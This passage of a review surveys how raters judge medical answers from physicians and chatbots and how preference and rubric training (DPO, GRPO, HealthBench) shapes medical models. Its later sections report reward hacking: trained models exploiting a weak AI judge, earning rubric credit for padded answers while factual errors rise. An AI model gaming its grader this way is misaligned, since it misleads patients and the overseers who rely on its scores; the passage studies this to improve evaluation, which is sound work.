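A more recent study, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, compared physicians' replies with answers from two much stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues took the 50 newest health questions on r/AskDocs on one day in June 2025, along with the most upvoted physician-tagged reply to each, and collected an answer to each question from both models. Four medical practitioners rated all 150 replies in ten areas, including accuracy, safety, completeness, clarity and empathy. For each area, they agreed or disagreed that the reply did well.

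In nine of the ten areas, at least 45% of the ratings of physician-tagged replies were negative. Gemini's replies received more than 90% positive ratings in nine areas, and GPT-5's did in seven. The physicians' replies did significantly worse than the models' in every area except references, where the results were similar.

The physicians' replies therefore still fared worse when raters were asked about accuracy separately. But Cornelisse and colleagues caution that they included the forum replies as examples of what the public can read, not as a benchmark of physicians' performance or formal care. They did not themselves check the physicians' credentials.

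The scoring method put brief replies at a disadvantage. Raters first imagined an expert's answer, then started from the lowest rating and moved up only if the reply avoided the faults listed for each higher rating. The worst fault in each area determined the score, and there was no neutral option. A reply that said only "not an emergency, see your doctor on Monday" could be correct and still lose marks for completeness, empathy and recognizing uncertainty. Raters did not know which model had written an answer, but the answers kept their formatting and links, so raters could probably often tell a forum reply from a chatbot's.

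Agreement between raters was limited. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the rubric on four tasks, which included the Reddit questions, images, and letters between physicians. Pairs of raters gave exactly the same rating 31 to 53% of the time, depending on the task. They agreed on whether a rating was positive or negative 59 to 80% of the time, counting "not applicable" as a third option. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how good or bad an answer was, but raters also often disagreed about whether it was good at all.

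Raters didn't always reward extra text. On the Reddit questions, they complained about irrelevant or wordy content in 35 comments, almost as many as the 40 in which they mentioned factual errors. A longer answer may win an overall comparison even when the rater thinks some of it is unnecessary.

### What makes an answer seem warm

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, examined what made the chatbot's replies seem empathetic. Trained students scored both replies to 65 of the original study's 195 questions for 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present), without knowing who had written each reply.

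| Feature | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 2.42 | 1.11 |
| Encourages follow-up | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| Uses collaborative language | 1.42 | 2.37 |
| Responds to the person's own situation | 1.56 | 2.41 |
| Has a clear structure | 1.29 | 2.04 |
| Validates feelings or expresses concern | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| Offers reassurance | 1.46 | 1.75 |
| Gives direct instructions | 1.78 | 1.58 |

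The largest difference was that physicians seemed more hurried than ChatGPT. Their expressions of concern and reassurance differed less. ChatGPT therefore seemed caring partly because its replies looked as though someone had taken time over them. Length and tidy formatting can create that impression even when the advice is no better.

Ruben and colleagues also asked 1,454 people without a clinical role to rate the replies. Among the physicians' replies, those with more structure and encouragement to follow up received higher empathy ratings, after accounting for how warm and technical they were. A developer who collects empathy labels may therefore end up training a model to use lists and suggest appointments.

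The evidence on confidence is weaker, because none of these researchers took the same advice and varied only how certain it sounded. The toothpick case suggests that unwarranted certainty needn't lower an answer's rating, even when the raters are clinicians. But physicians gave more direct instructions than ChatGPT and still scored lower, so a commanding tone doesn't seem to be why raters preferred ChatGPT's answers. Reassurance and polish may make an answer sound reliable without making it more forceful.

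Physicians often need to ask a question before they can give safe advice, but raters who judge one reply at a time never see whether asking led to a better answer. Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked for more information, because those imply a longer conversation.

### Patients and clinicians

Clinicians seem to have noticed the difference in warmth between ChatGPT's answers and physicians' at least as much as laypeople did. On the original 195 questions, clinicians rated ChatGPT 1.50 points higher than physicians for empathy. On the random third of those questions that Ruben and colleagues used, lay raters rated it only 0.65 points higher. The results don't divide neatly into patients rewarding warmth and clinicians rewarding accuracy.

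The gaps aren't strictly comparable. The clinicians read the two replies side by side, which makes a short reply look curt next to a long one. Each lay rater read only one reply, along with a sometimes false claim about who had written it. People may also mean different things by empathy. Ruben and colleagues cite research in which laypeople thought more about the overall relationship, while physicians focused more on their own emotional experience.

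For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of an advisory panel at Duke University's health system, nearly all of them current or former patients. Panel members read replies to three invented messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan showing possible cancer. Physicians wrote one set of replies. GPT-3.5 wrote the other, which physicians checked for accuracy and lightly edited.

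On five-point scales, the panel rated the AI replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. Most ratings of both kinds of reply expressed satisfaction, 85% for the AI replies and 76% for the physicians'. Patients' preference for AI drafts therefore seems real but modest, and strongest for warmth. But with only three messages, one unusually good or bad reply could have changed the averages. Because physicians had checked the AI replies, the survey also can't show whether patients would have noticed a medical error.

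Preferences also vary among patients. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) describes a study in which college-educated patients were somewhat less likely to prefer AI answers. If preferences vary with education, labels from volunteers will depend on who volunteers. In Cavalier and colleagues' panel, the members who replied were older and more educated than those who didn't.

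Clinicians may also rate an answer highly and still not use it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that raters often scored AI-drafted messages as well as clinicians' own or better, but that in hospital pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. Unlike a rater choosing between two replies, someone who sends a message takes responsibility for its details.

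### Lay raters and inaccurate answers

A preference for warmth would do less harm if laypeople could still recognize bad medical advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a preprint later published in *NEJM AI*. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers classified 84 answers as high accuracy and 66 as low accuracy.

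In the main comparison, 96 lay raters each read ten answers from a set of 90, without knowing who had written them. The set contained 30 answers from doctors and 60 from AI, 30 of each kind.

| Average rating | Doctors | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
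| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The inaccurate AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on every measure in the table, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Length is unlikely to explain them, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the inaccurate AI answers averaged 40, and the word counts didn't differ significantly.

Ease of reading may explain part of the result. In this group, lay raters scored their own understanding at 3.97 for doctors' answers and 4.48 for inaccurate AI answers, even though their scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly. Some of the doctors' answers were disjointed or full of typing errors. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, a doctor correctly said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer, that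 the surgery might help but there was no guarantee, was smoother but much less useful.

However, an answer could be rated "low accuracy" without any physician calling it wrong, for example if three of the four said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also seem to have known that a model had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. Some lay raters may therefore have approved of answers that were doubtful rather than wrong.

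GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far less accurate than current models, so the share of answers in the low-accuracy group, 44%, is a poor guide to the accuracy of today's health chatbots. The finding about laypeople is more likely to hold for current models. If laypeople can't detect errors in short, clumsy answers from an old model, there is little reason to expect them to detect rarer errors in polished ones.

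### Naming the source

Ruben and colleagues told lay raters that a reply came from a physician or from a chatbot, regardless of who had really written it. Raters scored empathy as follows:

| | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labeling a reply as a physician's raised its empathy rating by about 0.3 points, while replacing a physician's text with ChatGPT's raised it by about 1.0. The researchers' simpler comparison of the same replies gives a smaller gap of 0.65 between ChatGPT's text and physicians'. ChatGPT's replies were rated highest when labeled as a physician's. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, with a label effect of about 0.36.

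The size of the label effect is uncertain because the researchers excluded everyone who misremembered the reply's stated author or failed another check. This left 978 people in the physician group and 476 in the chatbot group. If the groups began at similar sizes, many more people were excluded from the chatbot group, and those who remained may have had stronger feelings about chatbots.

Cavalier and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Attributing a message to AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with attributing it to a human, and by 0.09 compared with not naming an author. The seriousness of the topic made no significant difference. In both studies, the text affected ratings more than the stated author did.

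When Shekar and colleagues labeled answers "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI", most ratings barely changed. People trusted accurate AI answers more under the "Doctor" label, but the label had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate ones.

Physicians may be more biased against AI answers than laypeople are. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated AI answers significantly lower than doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness, while the ratings of six others who didn't know the source showed no significant difference. Different physicians did each task, so some of the gap could be due to stricter raters in the first group.

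Developers who want raters to judge the answers themselves should hide the source, but that works only when the answers look alike. Lay raters in Shekar and colleagues' study guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance, whereas the evaluators of drug counselling almost always recognized ChatGPT. If one answer is terse and the other has headings and a sympathetic opening, removing the author's name may do very little to hide the source.

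### Whole answers and single sentences

Even when raters don't know the source of an answer, their accuracy ratings can reflect other qualities. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge answers to 100 patients' questions in two ways. The physicians rated answers as a whole, and they rated up to six sentences per answer one at a time, with the rest of the answer still visible. Three physicians judged each answer. The human answers came from a medical team at a health company, so they were a fairer test than quick replies on Reddit.

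| Correctness (0 to 1) | Average length in tokens | Judged whole | Judged by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The physicians' answers appeared to be the least correct when judged as a whole, but when judged sentence by sentence, they were as correct as GPT-4's and more correct than Llama's. A developer using the whole-answer judgments would have trained a model away from the physicians' answers for inaccuracy, even though the sentence-level judgments showed almost nothing wrong with them.

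Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters confuse length and elaboration with correctness, but they didn't test this. The shortest answers dropped most when physicians judged them as a whole, and the longest didn't drop at all, which fits that explanation. But the answers physicians wrote were only about 15% shorter than GPT-4's, which seems too small a difference to explain all of the drop.

Omissions may explain some of it, since a physician who reads a whole answer may mark it down for leaving out a warning, even if every sentence is true. Rating sentences one at a time can't catch omissions, and it can also miss errors that arise from two sentences together, such as inconsistent doses. The score of 0.99 therefore shows that the physicians' answers contained very few false statements, but they may still have left out something a patient needed.

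Physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated individual sentences than when they rated whole answers (kappa of about 0.9 versus 0.74). They agreed less about whether an answer addressed the question (about 0.3 versus 0.71), because relevance depends on how the parts fit together. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was poor either way. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying a checklist of risks, since raters otherwise have to think of any missing risks themselves.

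This is a good reason to collect more than a rater's choice of the better answer. Raters could mark false statements sentence by sentence, check for missing warnings against a list, and then judge relevance and warmth from the whole answer. Physicians could check the facts and warnings while patients judge the tone, so that neither group has to decide how much a kind tone makes up for an error.

The cost is manageable. Physicians took about four minutes to rate a whole answer and nearly eight to rate its sentences. Rating three sentences took about half as long as rating all six and gave similar results. At the $25 an hour that Bologna and colleagues paid, rating three sentences costs about $1.60 an answer, or $3.20 a pair. A developer could use the full form on a sample of pairs and compare the results with ordinary overall choices. If raters often chose answers with more false statements,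 the developer would know not to treat those choices as labels for accuracy.

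## Training experiments: effects on accuracy and completeness

Agreement studies and blind comparisons show only what raters prefer. To find out what a model learns from raters' labels, researchers train one on them and test it on questions it hasn't seen. The models in these experiments have 3 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the gains may be larger or smaller in the chatbots most people use.

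### Pairs of right and wrong answers

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT with DPO on several clinical tasks. They tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT, kept the best version of each, and trained it further with DPO. For DPO, they used the SFT answers as the preferred answers and added a rejected answer to each question.

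| Task and measure | Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 3: untuned, SFT, DPO | Mistral: untuned, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a urinary tract infection (F1) | Physician's diagnosis; the other diagnosis | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answer exam questions (accuracy) | Official answer; a wrong option | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarize a hospital stay (1 to 5) | GPT-4's summary; Llama 2's summary | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
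| Decide who should answer a patient's message (F1) | One physician's choice; the other option | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Decide whether the message is urgent (F1) | One physician's choice; the other option | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

The exam questions are the best test of accuracy. They came from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and the researchers removed the answer options so that the models had to produce a diagnosis or treatment themselves. At least two physicians graded each answer, and they agreed 97.2% of the time. Training with DPO on about 4,100 questions raised accuracy by eight percentage points for Llama and seven for Mistral.

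But these labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not which answer a physician preferred. The chosen answer came from the official key, and the rejected one was a wrong option picked at random. The experiment shows that DPO can make a model more accurate when the labels are accurate, but it didn't test labels from physicians or patients choosing between two plausible paragraphs.

Some of the improvement on exam questions may come from learning how to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that the untuned Llama 3 8B got 61% of MedQA questions right when given four options and allowed to reason before choosing. Its score on open-ended questions was 7%. Having options makes the test much easier, but a gap this large suggests that the model often contained relevant knowledge that its open-ended answers didn't show.

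Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO's negative examples help a model recognize more complex patterns. The message-sorting results don't fit this explanation neatly. Each decision had only two options, so identifying the wrong one added no information once the right one was known. DPO still raised Llama's score for choosing who should answer by 0.16. The gain must therefore have come from the training method or from the extra training. Extra training is the less likely explanation, because the researchers had continued SFT until the error on validation data stopped falling.

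The summary results are the weakest evidence in the table. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the tuned models' summaries, so a higher grade may mean only that the summaries had become more like GPT-4's. DPO needed two to four times as much computing time as SFT, and the extra time was wasted on the infection task, where SFT had already reached 0.97 or more.

### Preferences from GPT-4

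Very few medical datasets include a wrong answer for every right one. *UltraMedical*, like *Hippocrates*, used GPT-4 to label which answers were better. GPT-4 ranked eight answers, from several language models, to each of the 100,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues then used the top-ranked answer as the chosen one, picking GPT-4's own answer in a tie, and a random lower-ranked answer as the rejected one.

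*UltraMedical* tuned Llama 3 by SFT on 410,000 medical questions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and then by DPO. The table gives average accuracy on nine sets of multiple-choice questions.

| | Standard Llama 3 chat model | After medical SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 68.6% | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| 70 billion parameters | 82.7% | 84.6% | 85.6% |

SFT produced most of the improvement. DPO added only 1.4 points to the smaller model and about 1 to the larger one, and Zhang and colleagues describe such gains as "not particularly significant". In the experiment by Savage and colleagues, DPO added several times as much accuracy with a small fraction of the preference pairs.

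A likely reason is that the labels measured different things. A rejected exam answer in the smaller study was always wrong, whereas a rejected answer in *UltraMedical* might reach the right conclusion with a weaker explanation. Training against such an answer can improve the model's explanations without changing which option it picks. The *UltraMedical* models had also trained on far more examples before DPO, so DPO had less room to improve them.

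Zhang and colleagues instead blame the fact that the answers came from other models and so didn't resemble what Llama would have written. They tried to fix this by having the tuned model write its own answers, which they scored with a reward model trained on the GPT-4 labels. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 77.3% to 77.5%, so the source of the answers doesn't seem to explain much, though they ran only one round and more might have helped.

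They also used the reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers. With the smaller model, this gave 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for taking the most common answer. With the larger model, it gave 85.3%, compared with 86.9% for the most common answer. The reward model had only 8 billion parameters, and apparently it couldn't reliably pick the best answers from a model that was better at medicine.

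Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of completeness. On K-QA, a set of patients' questions with free-form answers, the 8-billion-parameter *UltraMedical* model scored 0.72 for completeness, compared with 0.60 for the standard chat model, and 0.09 for hallucination, compared with 0.19. The 70-billion-parameter version also hallucinated less than the standard model of that size, but its completeness score was lower, at 0.61 compared with 0.65. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the scores combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning, so they are only weak evidence of the preference labels' effect.

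### Training a model to ask better questions

A complete answer sometimes depends on a detail the patient hasn't given. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) trained models to ask for such details using r/AskDocs threads, but not the forum's votes. The researchers took 4,463 follow-up questions that people had asked on the forum and had a large Llama model rewrite each one to be better or worse in a single respect.

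The rewrites covered six attributes of a good question, which should be clear, focused, easy for the patient to answer, medically accurate, relevant to the diagnosis, and free of leading wording that could bias it. The rewriting instructions determined the label for each preference pair. For example, a version rewritten to be clearer was labeled as the better one. An AI judge checked the pairs, and the researchers discarded the 13.9% on which it disagreed with the label.

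To test the models, the researchers made 302 multiple-choice cases from other r/AskDocs threads. Each model questioned a simulated patient, and a separate program used the patient's replies to choose an answer, such as a diagnosis.

| | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama model | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| SFT on people's forum questions | 79.0% | 85.1% |
| SFT on forum questions and improved rewrites | 83.8% | 85.8% |
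| DPO with a single better-or-worse label | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| DPO with six separate attributes | 87.7% | 88.1% |

Better questions clearly improved accuracy, and even plain imitation of people on the forum raised it by 5 to 13 points. The further gain from separating the attributes is less certain, since it amounts to 12 cases for the smaller model and 7 for the larger one, but a gain is what one would expect if a single label hides the reason for a choice. Medical experts preferred the questions from each of the two smaller DPO models to the untuned model's 59.4% of the time, so their preferences did not reflect the difference in accuracy between the two.

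The mismatch was larger with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use with a reward model. In one version, the researchers trained a reward model for each attribute and averaged the reward models' parameters. An AI judge preferred the tuned model's questions to the untuned model's 98% of the time, and experts preferred them 86% of the time. But the tuned model's diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%, lower than the 87.7% of the model tuned with DPO, even though the judge preferred the DPO model's questions only 65% of the time.

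That gap is only ten cases, so the PPO model may not have been worse. It is still striking that such a large rise in preference brought no visible gain in accuracy. Li and colleagues point out that the simulated patient knew only what the original poster had written, so it could not always answer even an excellent question. The diagnosis program also reached only 86.8% when given all the information, which left little room for improvement. The researchers suggest that models above that figure had developed new reasoning abilities, but the best score in the table exceeds it by four cases, which could easily be chance.

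To check the AI judge, the study compared questions written by verified experts with questions written by non-experts. The judge preferred the experts' questions more often. That is reassuring about the judge, but it doesn't show whether a model would learn more from experts' questions.

### Rubrics in place of preference pairs

Most of the recent experiments grade answers with rubrics. They typically use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a question, often 8 or 16, and an AI judge scores each against the rubric. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, for example, the 0.6 answer becomes more likely and the 0.4 answer less likely. The model learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same score.

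Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to compare sources of rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested it on another 1,000, with these results:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
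| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Training with physicians' rubrics gave slightly lower scores than training with AI-written rubrics based on reference answers, even though the test also used physicians' rubrics. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a developer who already has good reference answers may not need physicians to write rubrics. When the AI wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was about four points lower, so expert knowledge still mattered, whether it came as answers or as rubrics.

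In a separate comparison, the model scored 37.2% whether or not the AI-written rubrics included criteria for avoiding mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that an AI has trouble predicting which mistakes a model will make, so the criteria it writes are too vague to catch them.

SFT also did badly in a pilot by Lyu and colleagues. They gave GPT-5.1 the rubric and a clinician's ideal answer for each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, had it write three answers to each question, and trained Qwen3-4B to imitate its answers. The score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but the score on 2,000 other questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. This failure to generalize may not apply to all SFT, since the *UltraMedical* results show that SFT can improve performance on new questions when it has hundreds of thousands of examples and the test is multiple choice.

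*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a larger project. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B on medical texts, fine-tuned it on two million supervised examples, and then applied three kinds of reinforcement learning, one of which used rubrics. An AI proposed criteria for these rubrics, and clinicians chose those that suited each case and weighted them on HealthBench's scale. Another model learned from these examples to write rubrics for new questions.

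The finished model scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 46.2 for GPT-5, which had just come out. Because the model went through so many stages, we can't tell from this score how much the clinicians' criteria contributed. The developers report that the automatic rubrics matched experts' rubrics 92.7% of the time, but they counted any two criteria that addressed the same general aspect of an answer as a match. A criterion that gave the wrong dose could have counted as a match for one that gave the right dose.

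### How much physicians' work added

Lyu and colleagues came closer to isolating the physicians' contribution. They trained Qwen3-4B on their 7,034 questions with three sets of rubrics: GPT-5.1's drafts, the physicians' revisions, and rubrics based on the general principles. A final version added the 16,872 extra questions.

| Rubrics | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Medical reasoning |
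|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 |
| Revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Based on the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Based on the principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 |

On the Hard subset, the AI drafts added 16 points and the physicians' revisions only 1.7 more. The 1.7 points understate the physicians' contribution because they measure only the edits, and even the drafts started from the physicians' majority verdicts. Physicians also helped refine the principles, so the last two rows depend on their work too.

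The physicians' edits seem more valuable on the other two tests. They added 4.1 points on HealthBench as a whole and 6.9 on medical reasoning, where the AI drafts had produced no gain. Lyu and colleagues conclude that their method does little for reasoning, which fits the results for the drafts but fits those for the physician-revised rubrics less well. They attribute the smaller gains to better use of outside guidance rather than deeper reasoning. With the edits, however, a score for safety and ethics fell from 85.3 to 81.7.

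The last two rows suggest that a developer with a limited budget should cover more questions rather than perfect the rubrics for a few. Lyu and colleagues tested this by training on between 1,000 and 20,000 different questions with the same total computation, so models given fewer questions trained on each one more times. Scores on HealthBench Hard rose with every increase in the number of questions, although each gain was smaller than the last.

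Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) later created rubrics without physicians. In *ConRub-Med*, they had three AI models propose criteria independently and kept only those that all three supported. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B on 5,166 questions, and its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 6.3 to 39.0. That is far above the 22.9 from physician-revised rubrics, but it doesn't show that AI-written rubrics are better, because the projects used different questions and amounts of training. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped within 20 training steps, when scores leveled off, while three passes through the *ConRub-Med* questions take about 480 steps.

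Zhu and colleagues tested the same trained model on HealthBench Hard three times, and its scores ranged from 37.9 to 40.0. The physicians' 1.7-point gain on that test is smaller than this 2.1-point range, so it may only reflect variation between runs.

Differences between training runs may be larger still. Zhu and colleagues added a second AI judge to break ties when all eight answers to a question had the same score. The judge affected training on only 90 of about 15,500 groups of answers, yet the model's score for following instructions rose from 44 to 75. So few groups are unlikely to have caused the whole increase, and because each version was trained only once, chance is a plausible explanation. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), unusually, averages its results over five runs.

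None of these studies compared forum votes, lay labels and physicians' labels by training the same model on each. Lyu and colleagues had almost everything they needed to compare two of the three, because each of their 7,034 pairs had both a user's label and three physicians' labels, but they never trained a model on the users' labels. The two sets would conflict on about 2,700 pairs, so models trained on them might well differ. Adding more user labels would then show whether any difference came from random errors or from different priorities.

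A similar experiment with forum votes would need physicians to relabel the 7,219 r/AskDocs pairs in SHP. At the $2.16 a pair that Lyu and colleagues spent, this would cost less than $16,000. None of these experiments measured how replacing forum votes with physicians' labels affects a trained model, so the case for preferring physicians' labels when training medical models still rests on audits, agreement studies and theory.

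### Better answers or better rubric scores

Most of the rubric results are open to a serious objection. If researchers train a model on rubrics and then test it on similar ones, a higher score may mean only that the model has learned what earns points on rubrics. The risk is greater if the same AI judge marks the answers in both training and testing, since the model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

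The overlap between training and evaluation varies between studies. Gunjal and colleagues trained and tested on HealthBench in their comparison of rubric sources, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in their main evaluation. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* describes training on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and testing on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps HealthBench's Hard subset for testing but trains on the physicians' criteria for the rest.

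Testing on new conversations prevents a model from relying on memorized answers, but it can still learn what HealthBench's physicians usually ask for, such as a list of warning signs. Those habits may be good medicine, but if the criteria leave out something important, the test won't measure it.

Lyu and colleagues avoided some of the overlap by training on other questions and using Qwen3-32B as the judge, while GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench test. But they had chosen Qwen3-32B partly because it agreed with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench criteria. Training on medical questions with physician-revised rubrics also raised the model's score for creative writing from 13.2 to 55.3, which better medical knowledge can't explain. The model had probably become more thorough or more polished in general, and part of its medical gain may have the same cause.

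The *ConRub-Med* results make the gap between rubric scores and medical knowledge especially clear. The last three models in this table wrote the rubrics.

| | HealthBench Hard | MedXpertQA (difficult exam questions) | PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 6.3 | 16.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 39.0 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.7 | 45.1 | 73.8 |
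| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 46.2 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 37.2 | 73.4 |

After training, the small model beat all three of its teacher models on HealthBench Hard, but its exam score barely changed and its score on research abstracts fell. It had learned to write answers that score well on HealthBench without learning much more medicine, so its score of 39.0 is not evidence that it has more medical knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such answers may still help patients, because a model that can recognize when someone needs to go to hospital is useful even if it can't diagnose a rare disease.

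### A direct test of the objection

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores and overall quality can move in opposite directions. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions with AI-written rubrics, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with a panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

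The weaker judge was easy to exploit. Its scores kept rising during training, while the panel's leveled off. Early on, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the model had newly received credit for, and by the end it rejected 65%. Across all the medical and science runs, about a third of the bad decisions gave credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. For example, a judge might give credit for "explains the risk of bleeding and says when to seek help" when the answer only mentions bleeding.

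With GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected only 15 to 21% of new credits, and the share didn't grow. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so their physician-written and AI-written rubrics may have looked similar partly because the judge couldn't apply either accurately.

A stronger judge didn't solve the larger problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the tuned model's answers with the original model's. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the tuned model's answers changed as follows:

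| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. An answer to the sore-throat question could therefore gain credit for mentioning six warning signs and lose very little for two false statements about antibiotics. Answers also became 2.8 times as long, which can make a model less reliable even if each claim is as likely to be true as before. If one claim in 20 is false, an answer with 10 claims contains half an error on average, and one with 28 claims contains 1.4.

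The tuned model's HealthBench score rose from about 23% to 32%, even though the rubric-free judges again found its answers more complete but less accurate. HealthBench's criteria are better balanced than the training rubrics, with about 22% of their weight on errors and unwanted content, but most of the weight is still on including wanted content.

This is the best evidence for the circularity objection, though it has weaknesses. Each version was trained only once. AI models made all the judgments of overall quality, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers. The instructions for judging without rubrics also told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the original model. But the researchers counted individual claims and found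 more incorrect ones as training went on, so the judges weren't merely objecting to length.

### Rewards that count errors and length

Scoring wrong information lower than missing information may avoid some of the damage. Most rubric systems give no credit for a criterion whether an answer omits the point or gets it wrong. Zhu and colleagues instead gave 1 for correct information, 0 for missing information and −1 for wrong information. An answer that covers eight of ten points correctly and omits the other two scores 0.8 under either system. If it gets those two wrong, it still scores 0.8 under ordinary scoring but 0.6 under three-way scoring.

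With the same questions and criteria, three-way scoring raised the HealthBench Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4 and recovered most of the loss on PubMedQA, from 64.8 to 71.6. The training reward was lower, which suggests that some of the higher reward under ordinary scoring had come from false claims. These figures also come from single runs, but an improvement on PubMedQA is more convincing than one on HealthBench alone, because PubMedQA doesn't use rubrics.

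*Baichuan-M2* reports that rubric training made answers "cover everything". To counter this, it adds a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of an answer's length in tokens, so an answer of 400 tokens gets 0.2 and one of 1,600 tokens gets 0.1. The bonus applies only to answers with high rubric scores, and only once the group as a whole scores well enough, so the model can't gain from short, poor answers. In its tests, answers became shorter while scores on a sample of HealthBench continued to rise.

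Neither remedy helps if the judge can't recognize a false statement. Three-way scoring also penalizes only errors about points on the rubric, so Zhu and colleagues added two general criteria to every question, one for factual correctness and one for appropriateness. Because there are about ten other criteria, a false claim about something they don't cover would still lower the score relatively little.

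## Training experiments: effects on empathy, safety and agreement with the user

Rubric training can make answers more complete while adding errors, and training a model to be supportive could similarly improve its tone while making its medical content worse. Detecting this requires measuring the content as carefully as the tone, which researchers didn't do in two recent attempts to train supportive medical models.

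### Supportive answers for patients and caregivers

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, started with about 100,000 consultations from HealthCareMagic. For roughly half of them, GPT-4o mini rewrote the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust. It also rewrote the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion while keeping the information.

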